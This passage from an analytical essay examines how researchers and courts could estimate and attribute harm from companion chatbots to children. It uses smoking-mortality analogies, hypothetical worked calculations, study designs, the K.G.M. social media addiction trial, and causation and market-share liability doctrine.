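The best-known use of the attributable fraction includes this common denominator. For almost 30 years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has estimated how many Americans die from smoking. Its formula adds p(RR − 1) for current smokers to p(RR − 1) for former smokers, then divides the sum by one plus that sum. The CDC multiplies the resulting fraction by the number of deaths. Using this method, the Office of the Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed at least 473,300 Black, White and Hispanic adults a year from 2010 to 2018. States suing cigarette companies relied on related calculations to claim medical costs.

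Smoking's effects are much easier to separate from those of other causes than chatbots' effects are. *Predicting the mortality of smoking attributable to cancer in Qingdao, China* uses a relative risk for lung cancer of 22.5 in men and 14.1 in women. If a hidden factor as strong and as unevenly spread as loneliness in the hypothetical state had inflated the figure for men, the true relative risk would be 18, and the share of male smokers' lung cancers due to smoking would fall from 95.6% to 94.4%. For chatbots, accounting for loneliness cut the share of heavy users' cases due to the product from 33.3% to 16.7%.

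The tobacco industry complained that the official estimates of deaths from smoking ignored smokers' lower education and income. Thun, Apicella and Henley (2000), in *Smoking vs Other Risk Factors as the Cause of Smoking-Attributable Deaths*, reanalyzed a study of 974,150 adults and adjusted for education, occupation, race, alcohol and diet. The adjustment lowered the estimate by about 1%, from 401,109 deaths a year to 396,741.

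The data on smoking are better too. A death certificate may give the wrong cause, but it leaves no doubt that someone has died, whereas two teachers can disagree about whether a child compromises well. Most adults can say whether they smoke, and cigarettes change little from year to year. Even so, the estimates of deaths due to smoking are not exact. *Methodological issues in estimating smoking attributable mortality* (2000) reports that one data source gave a total 19% larger than another, although the two agreed on lung cancer. The Office of the Surgeon General acknowledges that the large volunteer study behind many of the estimates underrepresents some poorer ethnic groups, and that the Office's newer analysis recorded people's smoking only at the start.

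The most important difference is that the CDC's standard method calculates fractions only for diseases that the Surgeon General has already judged smoking to cause, after reviewing the evidence for each. The formula cannot establish causation, because it converts any association into a share of cases. In their 2020 paper, Ferguson and colleagues joke that someone could use it to calculate how much heart disease is attributable to visiting the doctor. A fraction for companion chatbots calculated from today's surveys would be wrong for the same reason if children who are already struggling are more likely to seek them out.

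## Separating one product's effect from its rivals'

Suppose companion chatbots caused all 4,000 excess cases in the hypothetical state. To divide those cases among the three products, researchers need to know how much time minors spend on each one and how much risk each minute adds. Minors spend 60% of their companion chatbot time on product A, 30% on B and 10% on C. Compared with a minute on A, a minute on B adds twice the risk and a minute on C adds four times the risk.

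Multiplying minutes by risk gives 60 × 1 = 60 for A, 30 × 2 = 60 for B and 10 × 4 = 40 for C, or 160 in total. Each unit represents 4,000/160 = 25 cases, so A and B each account for 1,500 cases. C accounts for 1,000 cases, a quarter of the total, with a tenth of the minutes.

An error in one product's estimated risk changes the number of cases attributed to all three. If a minute on C were only twice as risky as a minute on A, C would account for 571 cases and A for 1,714. If it were six times as risky, each product would account for 1,333. A's maker therefore has good reason to pay for research on C, since a higher risk estimate for C lowers the number of cases attributed to A.

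### Measuring how much children use each product

Company logs are the most detailed source. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to their accounts and used software to label the emotional content of their conversations.

 

But a company's logs cover only its own product. Of 408 people who donated their ChatGPT histories for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. Logs can also get a child's age wrong. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up to Character.AI with a false age. The company's records could then count a 14-year-old as an adult. Chatbot logs also don't measure how well a child gets on with classmates.

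Outside researchers rarely see these logs. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026) argues that social media companies could dispute findings about harm partly because independent researchers lacked the companies' internal data. He testified for the state in that case.

One exception is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Meta employees worked on the study with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But such a study still needs the company's cooperation.

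A company may also fail before anyone studies its records. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October. The commentator Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one prospective buyer has bid $10 million for assets including the app and users' chat histories. Evidence about past harm could disappear unless a law or court order requires the buyer to keep those histories.

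Records from children's own devices cover several products at once. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used a parental monitoring app to follow 6,488 children, of whom 1,632 used ChatGPT, 172 used PolyBuzz and 128 used Character.AI. These figures may overstate ChatGPT's lead because the researchers detected ChatGPT from both typing and network traffic, but the other apps from typing alone.

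In their later analysis of what children typed, Maheux and colleagues could not see the chatbots' replies or tell whether a sibling had borrowed the phone. A day with no recorded typing could mean that the child had not used a chatbot or had switched off the monitoring keyboard. Nearly 99% of the children in that study used Apple devices. *Study: Teens use cellphones for an hour a day at school*, from the University of Washington, describes monitoring that was possible only on Android phones.

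Users can also donate their chat histories to researchers. European data protection law lets people request their own records, and 300 ChatGPT users did so for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). The files included the time of each message and the model that answered it, which would let researchers tell which version a child had used.

People who donate their chat histories may differ from those who do not. The 237 Character.AI users who donated theirs for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) had used chatbots for longer and confided in them more than the other participants did. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to donate. The problem is worse in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which collected logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Those logs may help researchers study how harm develops,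 but researchers cannot use them to estimate how common it is, because the sample leaves out users who were not harmed.

Surveys can ask about every product and about friendships, but people describe their own use poorly. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said they used chatbots for with the chat histories they donated. When seeking answers to personal questions was one of a person's three most common uses, they omitted it or ranked it near the bottom in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for other uses. If teenagers do the same, surveys will miss much of the companion use of general products such as ChatGPT. They will miss less of it for Character.AI, since few people would say they use that app for homework.

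### Why average use misleads

Children in the phone study who used chatbots spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day. The published figures imply that this child spent more time with chatbots than the lighter half of the users, about 1,000 children, combined.

Social media use is uneven too. Lubin reports that the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram between 2020 and 2024. He argues that the worst harms are concentrated in such groups, so the effect on a typical user is a poor measure of those harms.

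The calculation that divides the 4,000 cases assumes that every minute on a product adds the same risk. Two chatbots could both average 20 minutes a day per child if every child spent 20 minutes on the first, while a tenth of the children spent 200 minutes on the second and the rest almost none. If harm began only after two hours a day, the first chatbot would harm nobody, even though its average is the same.

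Minutes of use may also be the wrong measure. In the trial in which adults gave up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while the number of minutes a day they had used AI made no difference. If children respond similarly, a girl who has chatted for ten minutes a day since she was nine could be at greater risk than a boy who started last month and chats for an hour a day.

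### Designs that isolate one product

Even perfect records of use would not reveal the risk per minute, because children who choose C may have been lonelier to begin with than children who choose A. Researchers therefore need something that changes the use of one product for reasons unrelated to the children.

A company can measure the effect of changing its own product with an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions. In one such test, used as evidence in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, people who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on Facebook, according to PPC Land. A chatbot company could make its product less agreeable for a random half of its young users and, with their parents' permission, compare teachers' ratings of the two groups a year later. A large company could easily find the roughly 2,300 children per group needed to detect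 an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. But the test would miss any harm that both versions cause.

Researchers can instead pay people to give up one product, as Allcott and colleagues did in the 2020 election experiments mentioned earlier. The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, two products from the same company affect different people, and a study that combined them would hide this difference.

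Trials that take individuals off social media can miss effects on whole groups of friends. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) recommends assigning whole groups instead, and suggests that this could also help in studying widespread access to generative AI. To compare products A and B, researchers could randomly assign each school to offer one of them, though pupils might still use the other at home.

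A product's launch can help separate its effect from its rivals' if it reaches some places before others, as Facebook did. A new version can help too, but only if it differs enough from the old one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found most of the product's safeguards did not work. If so, a study that found no improvement after the launch might show only that the product had changed little.

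An outage cuts off all of a product's users at once, whether or not they would have chosen to quit. But an outage of a few hours is too short to change a child's social skills, so it can only show which products people turn to when their usual one is unavailable.

### A worked comparison

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in a group that lost a product with the change in a group that kept it. Suppose the hypothetical state makes B's company close the app to minors, while a neighboring state with the same number of children does nothing. Teachers in both states rate children's social skills before the closure and a year after.

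| Share of children below the cut-off | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that closed B to minors | 12.0% | 11.8% | −0.2 points |
| Neighboring state | 11.0% | 11.4% | +0.4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.6 points |

A before-and-after comparison of the state that closed B suggests that the closure prevented 400 cases (0.2% of 200,000 children). A comparison of the two states only in the year after makes that state look worse off than its neighbor. But the share of children affected rose by 0.4 points in the neighboring state. If it would have risen as much in the state that closed B without the closure, the closure reduced it by 0.6 points, or 1,200 cases.

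This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Without the closure, the share would have changed by the same amount in both states. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but cannot observe what would have happened afterwards.
- Nothing else that affects social skills changed in only one state, such as a new ban on phones in schools.
- The closure did not affect children in the neighboring state, for example through friends across the border.
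- Children did not change their habits before the closure because they knew it was coming.
- Teachers in both states kept their standards the same. A teacher who has heard that B is gone may expect better behavior and see it.
- The mix of children in each state did not change differently, for example because families moved to keep access to B.

Researchers can make some of these assumptions more plausible by choosing the comparison group carefully. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimated how ChatGPT had changed people's use of the words it uses unusually often by comparing them with other words. The comparison fails if ChatGPT also changed the use of those other words, so the researchers excluded close synonyms and words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely from the comparison group. A study of children could similarly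 avoid comparing a product's users with their classmates or siblings.

The estimate also needs a lot of data. If teachers rate all 200,000 children in each state both times, chance alone leaves a 95% confidence interval of roughly 600 to 1,800 cases. If they instead rate a separate random sample of 2,000 children per state each time, the margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points, nearly five times the effect.

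Even if every assumption holds, 1,200 understates the number of cases that B caused. In this example, B caused 1,500 cases, but 40% of its minutes moved to A, where they caused 300 new ones. The example also assumes that children recover within a year, and slower recovery would make the comparison understate B's harm further.

### What happened when chatbots were withdrawn

Italy blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in spring 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in countries without a ban. It also repeated the calculation for dates in April 2022, when there was no ban, because an effect then would suggest that the method was faulty. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) concluded that output fell substantially but soon recovered as Italians found ways around the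 block. Teenagers would probably look for ways around a ban too, and a study that counted them all as non-users would underestimate the product's effect.

Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors is a more relevant case, but no published study appears to have used it to measure children's social skills. According to Fortune (2025), the company announced the change on October 29, 2025, and limited minors to two hours a day before ending open-ended chat for them by November 25. Minors therefore had almost four weeks to find a replacement.

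False ages would also shrink the measured difference between 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds. If 40% of the 17-year-old users had registered as adults and kept their access, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on those who lost it would appear as 0.06. Researchers could correct for this by dividing the measured difference by the share who lost access, if they knew that share. Allcott and colleagues made a similar correction for people who kept logging in.

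Losing a chatbot can itself be distressing. Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, then restored it in March for people who had joined before February. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the removal as a natural experiment to test whether such changes cause mourning and worse mental health. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes Replika users who seemed to grieve after updates, and whose low moods lasted from hours to a couple of months. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) suggests that restrictions may be hardest on young people who use a chatbot to cope. A company could cite their distress as evidence that its product had been helping them, so researchers should keep measuring long after the withdrawal.

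### Choosing the right comparison

When people stop using one product, they often turn to another. Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including four extra minutes a day on Instagram, which Meta also owns. People who left Instagram spent all of their freed time on other apps. The experiments therefore measured the combined effect of using less of one product and more of others. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking 36 AI services at once, but their trial cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect.

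Bans produce the same shift on a larger scale. After India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Facebook rose by more than 60% and time on Instagram roughly doubled compared with estimates of use without the ban, according to PPC Land. These figures show where people go when a product disappears, but not how they respond to a smaller change, as ProMarket points out about the antitrust case. For example, children who would switch to product B if product A closed might stay with A if it only became less flattering.

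Suppose A disappears and 70% of its minutes move to B, while the rest go to activities that carry no risk. A's 1,500 cases disappear, but B gains 42 units of minutes at twice A's risk of 25 cases per unit, which adds 42 × 2 × 25 = 2,100 cases. The total rises by 600. Under a simple but-for test, which compares only the number of cases with and without A, A therefore counts as preventing 600 cases.

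The total would stay the same if half of A's minutes went to B, and would fall if fewer did. The table shows the effect of removing each product alone, assuming 70% of its minutes go to the rival named.

| Product removed | Change if all its minutes go to harmless activities | Change if 70% go to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1,500 | +600 (to B) |
| B | −1,500 | −975 (to A) |
| C | −1,000 | −825 (to A) |

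The figures in the last column add up to a net total of only 1,200 cases, although the three products together caused 4,000. If a court used these figures to decide what each company had caused, it would attribute most of the harm to no company, because each could point to the harm its rivals would have done in its place.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. A legislature considering a ban on A alone should use the last column, because it needs to know what children would do after the ban. A researcher measuring how much harm A does should compare it with no chatbot. A court deciding whether A's company designed it badly should usually compare A with the same product without the disputed feature.

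In the previous section's example, a safer design would have prevented 2,400 of the 4,000 cases. If it cut each product's risk per minute by 60%, A's existing design would be responsible for 900 cases, B's for 900 and C's for 600. But if only A became safer and 20% of its minutes moved to B because children found A less appealing, the total would fall by just 420. That figure is a better argument for requiring all three companies to change than for excusing A, though A's company could use it to argue against making the change alone.

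### New versions and borrowed models

A product's risk can also change from one version to the next. Suppose B's company released a safer version halfway through the year, and children spent equal time on the two. If the old version was three times as risky per minute as A and the new one only as risky as A, B's average risk per minute would still be twice A's. The old version would account for 1,125 of B's 1,500 cases and the new one for 375. Without dated records of which version each child used, researchers could not separate the two versions' effects, and a jury might blame the company for a product it had already improved.

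Many chatbot apps run on a model made by another company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students who used Replika when it ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The app's company usually adds the character's personality, memory and notifications, so harm could come from the model, these additions or both.

Suppose B runs on a model made by A's company, so that the company's model is involved in 90% of the minutes and 3,000 of the 4,000 cases. If removing B's romantic persona made B no riskier than A, it would prevent 750 of B's 1,500 cases. But the persona might be harmless on a model that often disagreed with its users. Then either removing the persona or switching to such a model could prevent those 750 cases. Researchers could test this by running the same persona on several models and comparing the replies, but they would still need evidence of how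 those replies affect children.

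## Proving causation for one child

Suppose the parents of a 14-year-old girl in the hypothetical state sue the maker of product A. She uses its chatbot heavily, and her teacher rates her below the cut-off for serious difficulty. Both sides accept that heavy use raises the share of children below the cut-off from 10% to 15%. The company can still deny that its chatbot harmed this girl, because some children who never use a chatbot also fall below the cut-off. Her parents have to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused her difficulties.

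### The doubling rule

Of every 100 heavy users, 15 fall below the cut-off, and 10 would have done so without a chatbot. If nothing distinguishes the girl from the other 14, the chance that she is one of the five extra cases is 5/15, or one third. This is the simplest estimate of the probability of causation. In general, if the risk among the unexposed is r, the risk among the exposed is r × RR, and the difference between them is r × (RR − 1). Dividing the difference by the risk among the exposed gives:

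**probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR**

A relative risk of 2 corresponds to a 50% probability that the exposure caused a given case, so a relative risk above 2 makes causation "more likely than not". Some courts have made this threshold a rule. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges applied California law and ruled against the families, partly because their experts had not shown that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

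Few plaintiffs could meet that standard with current evidence on chatbots. Daily users in Common Sense Media's survey were about 1.6 times as likely to be lonely as children who rarely or never used AI. Even if chatbots had caused the entire gap, the formula would give a probability below 40%.

The rule also makes total compensation out of proportion to the harm caused. In the hypothetical state, 12,000 heavy users are below the cut-off, 4,000 of them because of chatbots. That is a relative risk of 1.5, so all 12,000 would lose in court and the companies would pay nothing. If the relative risk were 2.1, every heavy user below the cut-off would win, and the companies would pay for all the cases although they had caused only 52% of them.

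### Why the true probability may be higher

Greenland and Robins's warning about attributable fractions also applies here. The formula counts only excess cases, so it misses children whose difficulties a chatbot merely brought on sooner. If there are many such children, the chance that the chatbot contributed to a particular girl's difficulties is more than one third, and counting cases cannot show how much more. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not prove that the product probably did not harm her.

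The formula also assumes that chatbots never help anyone. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out what follows without that assumption in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If the groups are otherwise alike, the data allow any probability between these limits:

- Lower limit: (15% − 10%)/15% = one third
- Upper limit: 90%/15% = 6, which becomes 1, because no probability can exceed 1

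The 90% is the share of children who would be fine without a chatbot. At the lower limit, chatbots help nobody, so the 15 children in every 100 who struggle with chatbots include all ten who would have struggled anyway. At the upper limit, chatbots keep all ten of those children from struggling and harm 15 others who would have been fine. Both cases produce the same rates, 10% without chatbots and 15% with them, so even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish between them.

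The upper limit is hard to believe, since chatbots would have to rescue every child who was going to struggle. A milder version is plausible. If chatbots pushed 6,000 of the state's heavy users below the cut-off and lifted 2,000 above it, they would have harmed exactly half of the 12,000 now below it. The girl's lawyers would benefit from evidence that chatbots help some children, because more children must then have been harmed to produce the same total. Exactly half would still not be enough to win. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, cite rulings that a judge must decide for the defendant when the probabilities are evenly balanced.

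### Ruling out other causes

An expert who testifies about one patient usually tries to improve on the group figure by using the patient's history. In this method, known as differential etiology, the expert lists the possible causes of the patient's condition, rules out those that don't fit, such as a divorce that came after the difficulties began, and judges which of the rest is most likely.

Suppose that six of the ten heavy users who would have struggled anyway had serious trouble at home, and that none of the five extra cases did. If the expert rules out trouble at home for the girl, she is one of the nine remaining children. Chatbots harmed five of them, so her probability of causation rises from one third to 5/9, or 56%. But chatbots may do the most harm to children who are already vulnerable. If three of the five extra cases also had trouble at home, six children remain, and chatbots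 harmed two of them. Her probability is then still one third, so ruling out trouble at home does not raise it.

Elimination works best when doctors know most of a condition's causes. Many children fall behind socially for reasons nobody can identify, and an expert cannot rule those out. The method also cannot establish general causation, because the chatbot belongs on the list of possible causes only if other evidence shows that it can cause such difficulties. But under California law, according to the instruction's notes, a plaintiff need not eliminate every possibility that something else was responsible.

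### How the substantial factor test helps

The substantial factor test requires only a more than trivial contribution to the harm, and California's instruction allows for other causes. Its notes quote a ruling that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is enough. A companion instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), adds that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

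This lets a plaintiff prove a smaller contribution, but the jury must still find it more likely than not that the product contributed. The but-for test also still applies unless causes overlap, and a 2017 ruling in a cigarette case extended that exception to combinations of causes. If any two of products A, B and C would have been enough to cause a girl's difficulties, removing one would not have prevented them, but a jury could still hold all three companies responsible.

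The test helps plaintiffs most when harm is a matter of degree. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot lowers every user's social skills by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to raise the share below the cut-off from 10% to 15%. Only a third of the heavy users below the cut-off are there because of the chatbot, but all of them have worse social skills than they would have had without it. A girl who would have been below the cut-off anyway could claim for the additional loss, although her lawyers would have to persuade a jury that it was large enough to count as an injury.

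### The K.G.M. trial

In the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial factor test. The plaintiff, identified in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said that social media had addicted her and worsened her mental health. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) lists injuries including anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

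K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before trial. Her remaining claims were that the companies had negligently designed or operated their platforms and had failed to warn of the danger. Jurors did not consider product liability because the court had held that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that it could not be liable because K.G.M. had mental health problems before she used TikTok. In her November 2025 order for the Los Angeles Superior Court, Kuhl answered that a jury would have to decide whether using TikTok had made those problems worse.

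Because of Section 230, the instructions let jurors blame features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, but not the posts and videos that K.G.M. saw. This made causation harder to judge in one respect, because jurors had to separate the effects of the features from the effects of the content.

K.G.M. testified that she kept scrolling for longer than she wanted to, including at night and during school. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot compared the platforms' features to slot machines, according to *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict*, a statement by K.G.M.'s lawyers, The Lanier Law Firm. The lawyers also presented a Meta-sponsored study of 1,000 teenagers, which found that those with past trauma were the most vulnerable to addiction. The study helped them answer the argument that her difficult childhood was to blame, since having had one could have made Instagram more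 dangerous for her. But the study was of other teenagers, so it could not show that this had happened to K.G.M.

The companies called as a witness Sonia Krishna, a child psychiatrist who had interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and read more than 200 medical records. *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Krishna blamed K.G.M.'s struggles on genetics, learning disorders, a volatile family, bullying and difficulty with peers. She testified that K.G.M.'s anxiety had begun before she used social media and that her disorders would have been the same without it. She added that K.G.M.'s grades had improved once her learning disabilities were treated.

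K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, attacked Krishna's lack of research experience in addiction and accused her of asking leading questions in the interview. He also suggested that all of K.G.M.'s earlier therapists and doctors had said social media contributed to her problems. Meta said none of them had identified it as *the* cause. Both statements could be true, and under the substantial factor test K.G.M. needed to prove only that social media had contributed.

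Meta's lawyer put the but-for test to the jurors by asking whether anything would be different "if you took Instagram away", according to a podcast by the law firm Barclay Damon. YouTube argued that K.G.M.'s use had declined as she grew older and that she had averaged only about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That figure is little evidence of her use in early childhood, because YouTube launched Shorts in 2020, when she was already a teenager. Her complaint about YouTube also concerned autoplay, which runs on ordinary videos.

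### The verdict and the appeal

Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. On the third day, they asked to rehear a YouTube engineer's testimony about gaps in K.G.M.'s user data and to review an audio clip from Meta's closing argument, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors revisit defense evidence in social media addiction trial deliberations* (2026). They later told Kuhl they were having trouble agreeing about one of the two defendants, according to The Jakarta Post's *US social media addiction trial jury struggles for consensus* (2026).

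On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and found that each company's negligence and failure to warn were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. The verdict required at least nine votes. Ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies, according to Good Morning America (2026).

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*.

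On June 9, Kuhl refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M., regardless of the content she saw on it. Kuhl also ruled that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices.

Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Section 230 is likely to be a central issue. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says the companies could also argue that K.G.M.'s lawyers failed to prove causation cleanly, given her earlier trauma. If the companies win on Section 230 alone, the appeal may not resolve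 the dispute over causation.

### What the 70/30 split means

The split is much less informative than the division of harm between two products that the earlier calculations were meant to produce, though it looks similar. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* required jurors to give each company a "percentage of responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm", and the percentages had to add up to 100%. The form listed only Meta and YouTube, with no line for her family, her genes, the children who bullied her, TikTok or Snap.

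The 70% is therefore Meta's share of whatever responsibility the two companies had. A juror who thought Instagram and YouTube together accounted for a fifth of K.G.M.'s problems could have agreed to the 70/30 split, which would make Instagram's share 14% of the whole. If TikTok and Snap had been included and each had been as responsible as YouTube, Meta's share would have been 70/160, or 44%, and YouTube's 19%.

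The jurors also didn't have to explain how they chose the numbers. They had heard that K.G.M. used YouTube less as she grew older, which may have lowered its share. They may also have considered how badly each company behaved. One juror, Victoria, said Mark Zuckerberg had changed his testimony "back and forth", according to The Standard's *He's the guru, juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate*. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she also told reporters the jury wanted the companies "to feel it", though the foreman said jurors had followed the law and tried to keep emotion out of their deliberations. The jury split the punitive damages 70/30, the same ratio as the responsibility for her harm, so jurors may have based both on a single judgment of blame.

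A researcher could not use the jury's split to compare the risk of a minute on Instagram with that of a minute on YouTube, because the jury considered one woman's use of each platform. The opposite split might be right for a boy who watched YouTube every night and seldom opened Instagram.

### Later test cases

Courts hold bellwether trials partly to learn how different juries respond to different plaintiffs, but the later Los Angeles cases have not provided that information. A 15-year-old boy from Florida was due to go to trial on July 27 but settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without any payment from it (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). His lawyers cited the overall success of the litigation and his worries about a trial lasting weeks.

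The next trial was to test the claims of two teenagers, S.J. from Illinois and K.D.B. from Mississippi. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. after jury selection began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on November 2, as CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports.

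These outcomes are almost no evidence about causation. A company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and a teenager with a strong case may drop it because he doesn't want strangers examining his medical records. The only verdict from these cases so far, K.G.M.'s, came from a divided jury.

### Class actions and personalized products

K.G.M.'s suit was one of thousands that the courts manage together but decide separately. In a class action, a few children could sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and one judgment would bind the whole class. That would make it affordable to sue over losses too small to justify separate trials. But in federal court, a class seeking damages must usually show that the questions its members share matter more than those that differ from person to person.

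Chatbots make a class action easier in one respect, because the same model answers millions of children and a careless design decision can affect them all. Class members could share evidence about what the company knew and whether its product can cause harm. But a chatbot also adapts to each user. After a quarrel, it may tell one girl that her friend was selfish and help another write an apology. A company would argue that the two girls used different products in every way that matters, and that a jury would have to read each girl's conversations to decide whether they had harmed her.

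In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to let a huge group of people exposed to asbestos settle as a class, partly because they had encountered different products, in different ways and for different periods. Children who use chatbots differ in those respects too, and they also receive different responses.

Lawyers could reduce the problem by basing the claim on something the company did to every user, such as training the model to agree with users or sending notifications that urge children to return. A class could then ask a court to order a change in the design without proving how each child had responded. Damages would still be difficult to award, because the class might prove that chatbots had harmed 4,000 of the 12,000 struggling heavy users without being able to show which ones.

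Paying each of the 12,000 children a third of her loss would make the companies pay roughly the right total, if the losses were similar. But it would also give money to 8,000 whom the chatbots had not pushed below the cut-off, and leave the other 4,000 with only a third of their losses. Courts are wary of such averaging. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to decide a sample of workers' claims and apply the average result to the rest, because the company was entitled to contest each worker's claim.

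## Dividing liability by market share

Courts that require each plaintiff to prove that a type of product injured her have sometimes let her recover damages without proving which company made the one she used. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each producer pays in proportion to its sales. California judges devised it for a drug whose maker thousands of women could not identify. Children can usually say which chatbots they used, so the original rule fits their cases poorly, but some later versions could help a court divide damages among several companies.

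### From two hunters to 200 drug companies

The doctrine began with *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two men hunting quail fired carelessly toward a companion at about the same moment, and pellets from one gun hit him in the eye. They had identical shotguns and ammunition, so nobody could tell whose shot it was. Each man was 50% likely to have fired it, just short of the "more likely than not" that the ordinary rule requires, so under that rule both would have escaped liability. California's highest court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so both were jointly and severally liable, meaning the injured man could collect all of his damages from either of them. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

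The drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) created the same problem on a much larger scale. Doctors prescribed this synthetic estrogen to prevent miscarriages from 1947 until 1971, when scientists linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Nobody had patented DES, and between 200 and 300 companies made it to the same formula. Pharmacists usually filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had. The cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then most mothers had forgotten what the pills looked like and many pharmacies had thrown away their records.

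Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, had a malignant bladder tumor and sued eleven companies, five of which were still in the case on appeal. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a four-to-three majority of the Supreme Court of California first explained why existing rules could not help her. In *Summers*, the man responsible was certainly one of the defendants, but a company that Sindell had not sued could easily have made her mother's pills. Nor had the companies conspired, since relying on one another's tests and marketing is not an agreement to sell an unsafe drug. In an earlier case about blasting caps, a federal judge had been willing to hold a whole industry responsible for its shared safety standards. But the blasting cap industry had only six companies, and the government had largely set the standards for drugs.

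The majority then adopted an idea that Naomi Sheiner, a law student, had published in 1978. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of sales unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had sold 90% of the drug.

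The best argument for the rule is that each company pays, in total, about what it would owe if it were known whose pills harmed whom. Suppose 1,000 daughters each lost $100,000, and one company sold 4% of the DES. Its pills injured about 40 of them, so it would owe about $4 million with perfect records. Under *Sindell* it pays $4,000 to each of the 1,000, which is also $4 million, though it pays about 960 women it never harmed and underpays the other 40. The majority added that negligent companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent plaintiff, and that the companies could insure against it.

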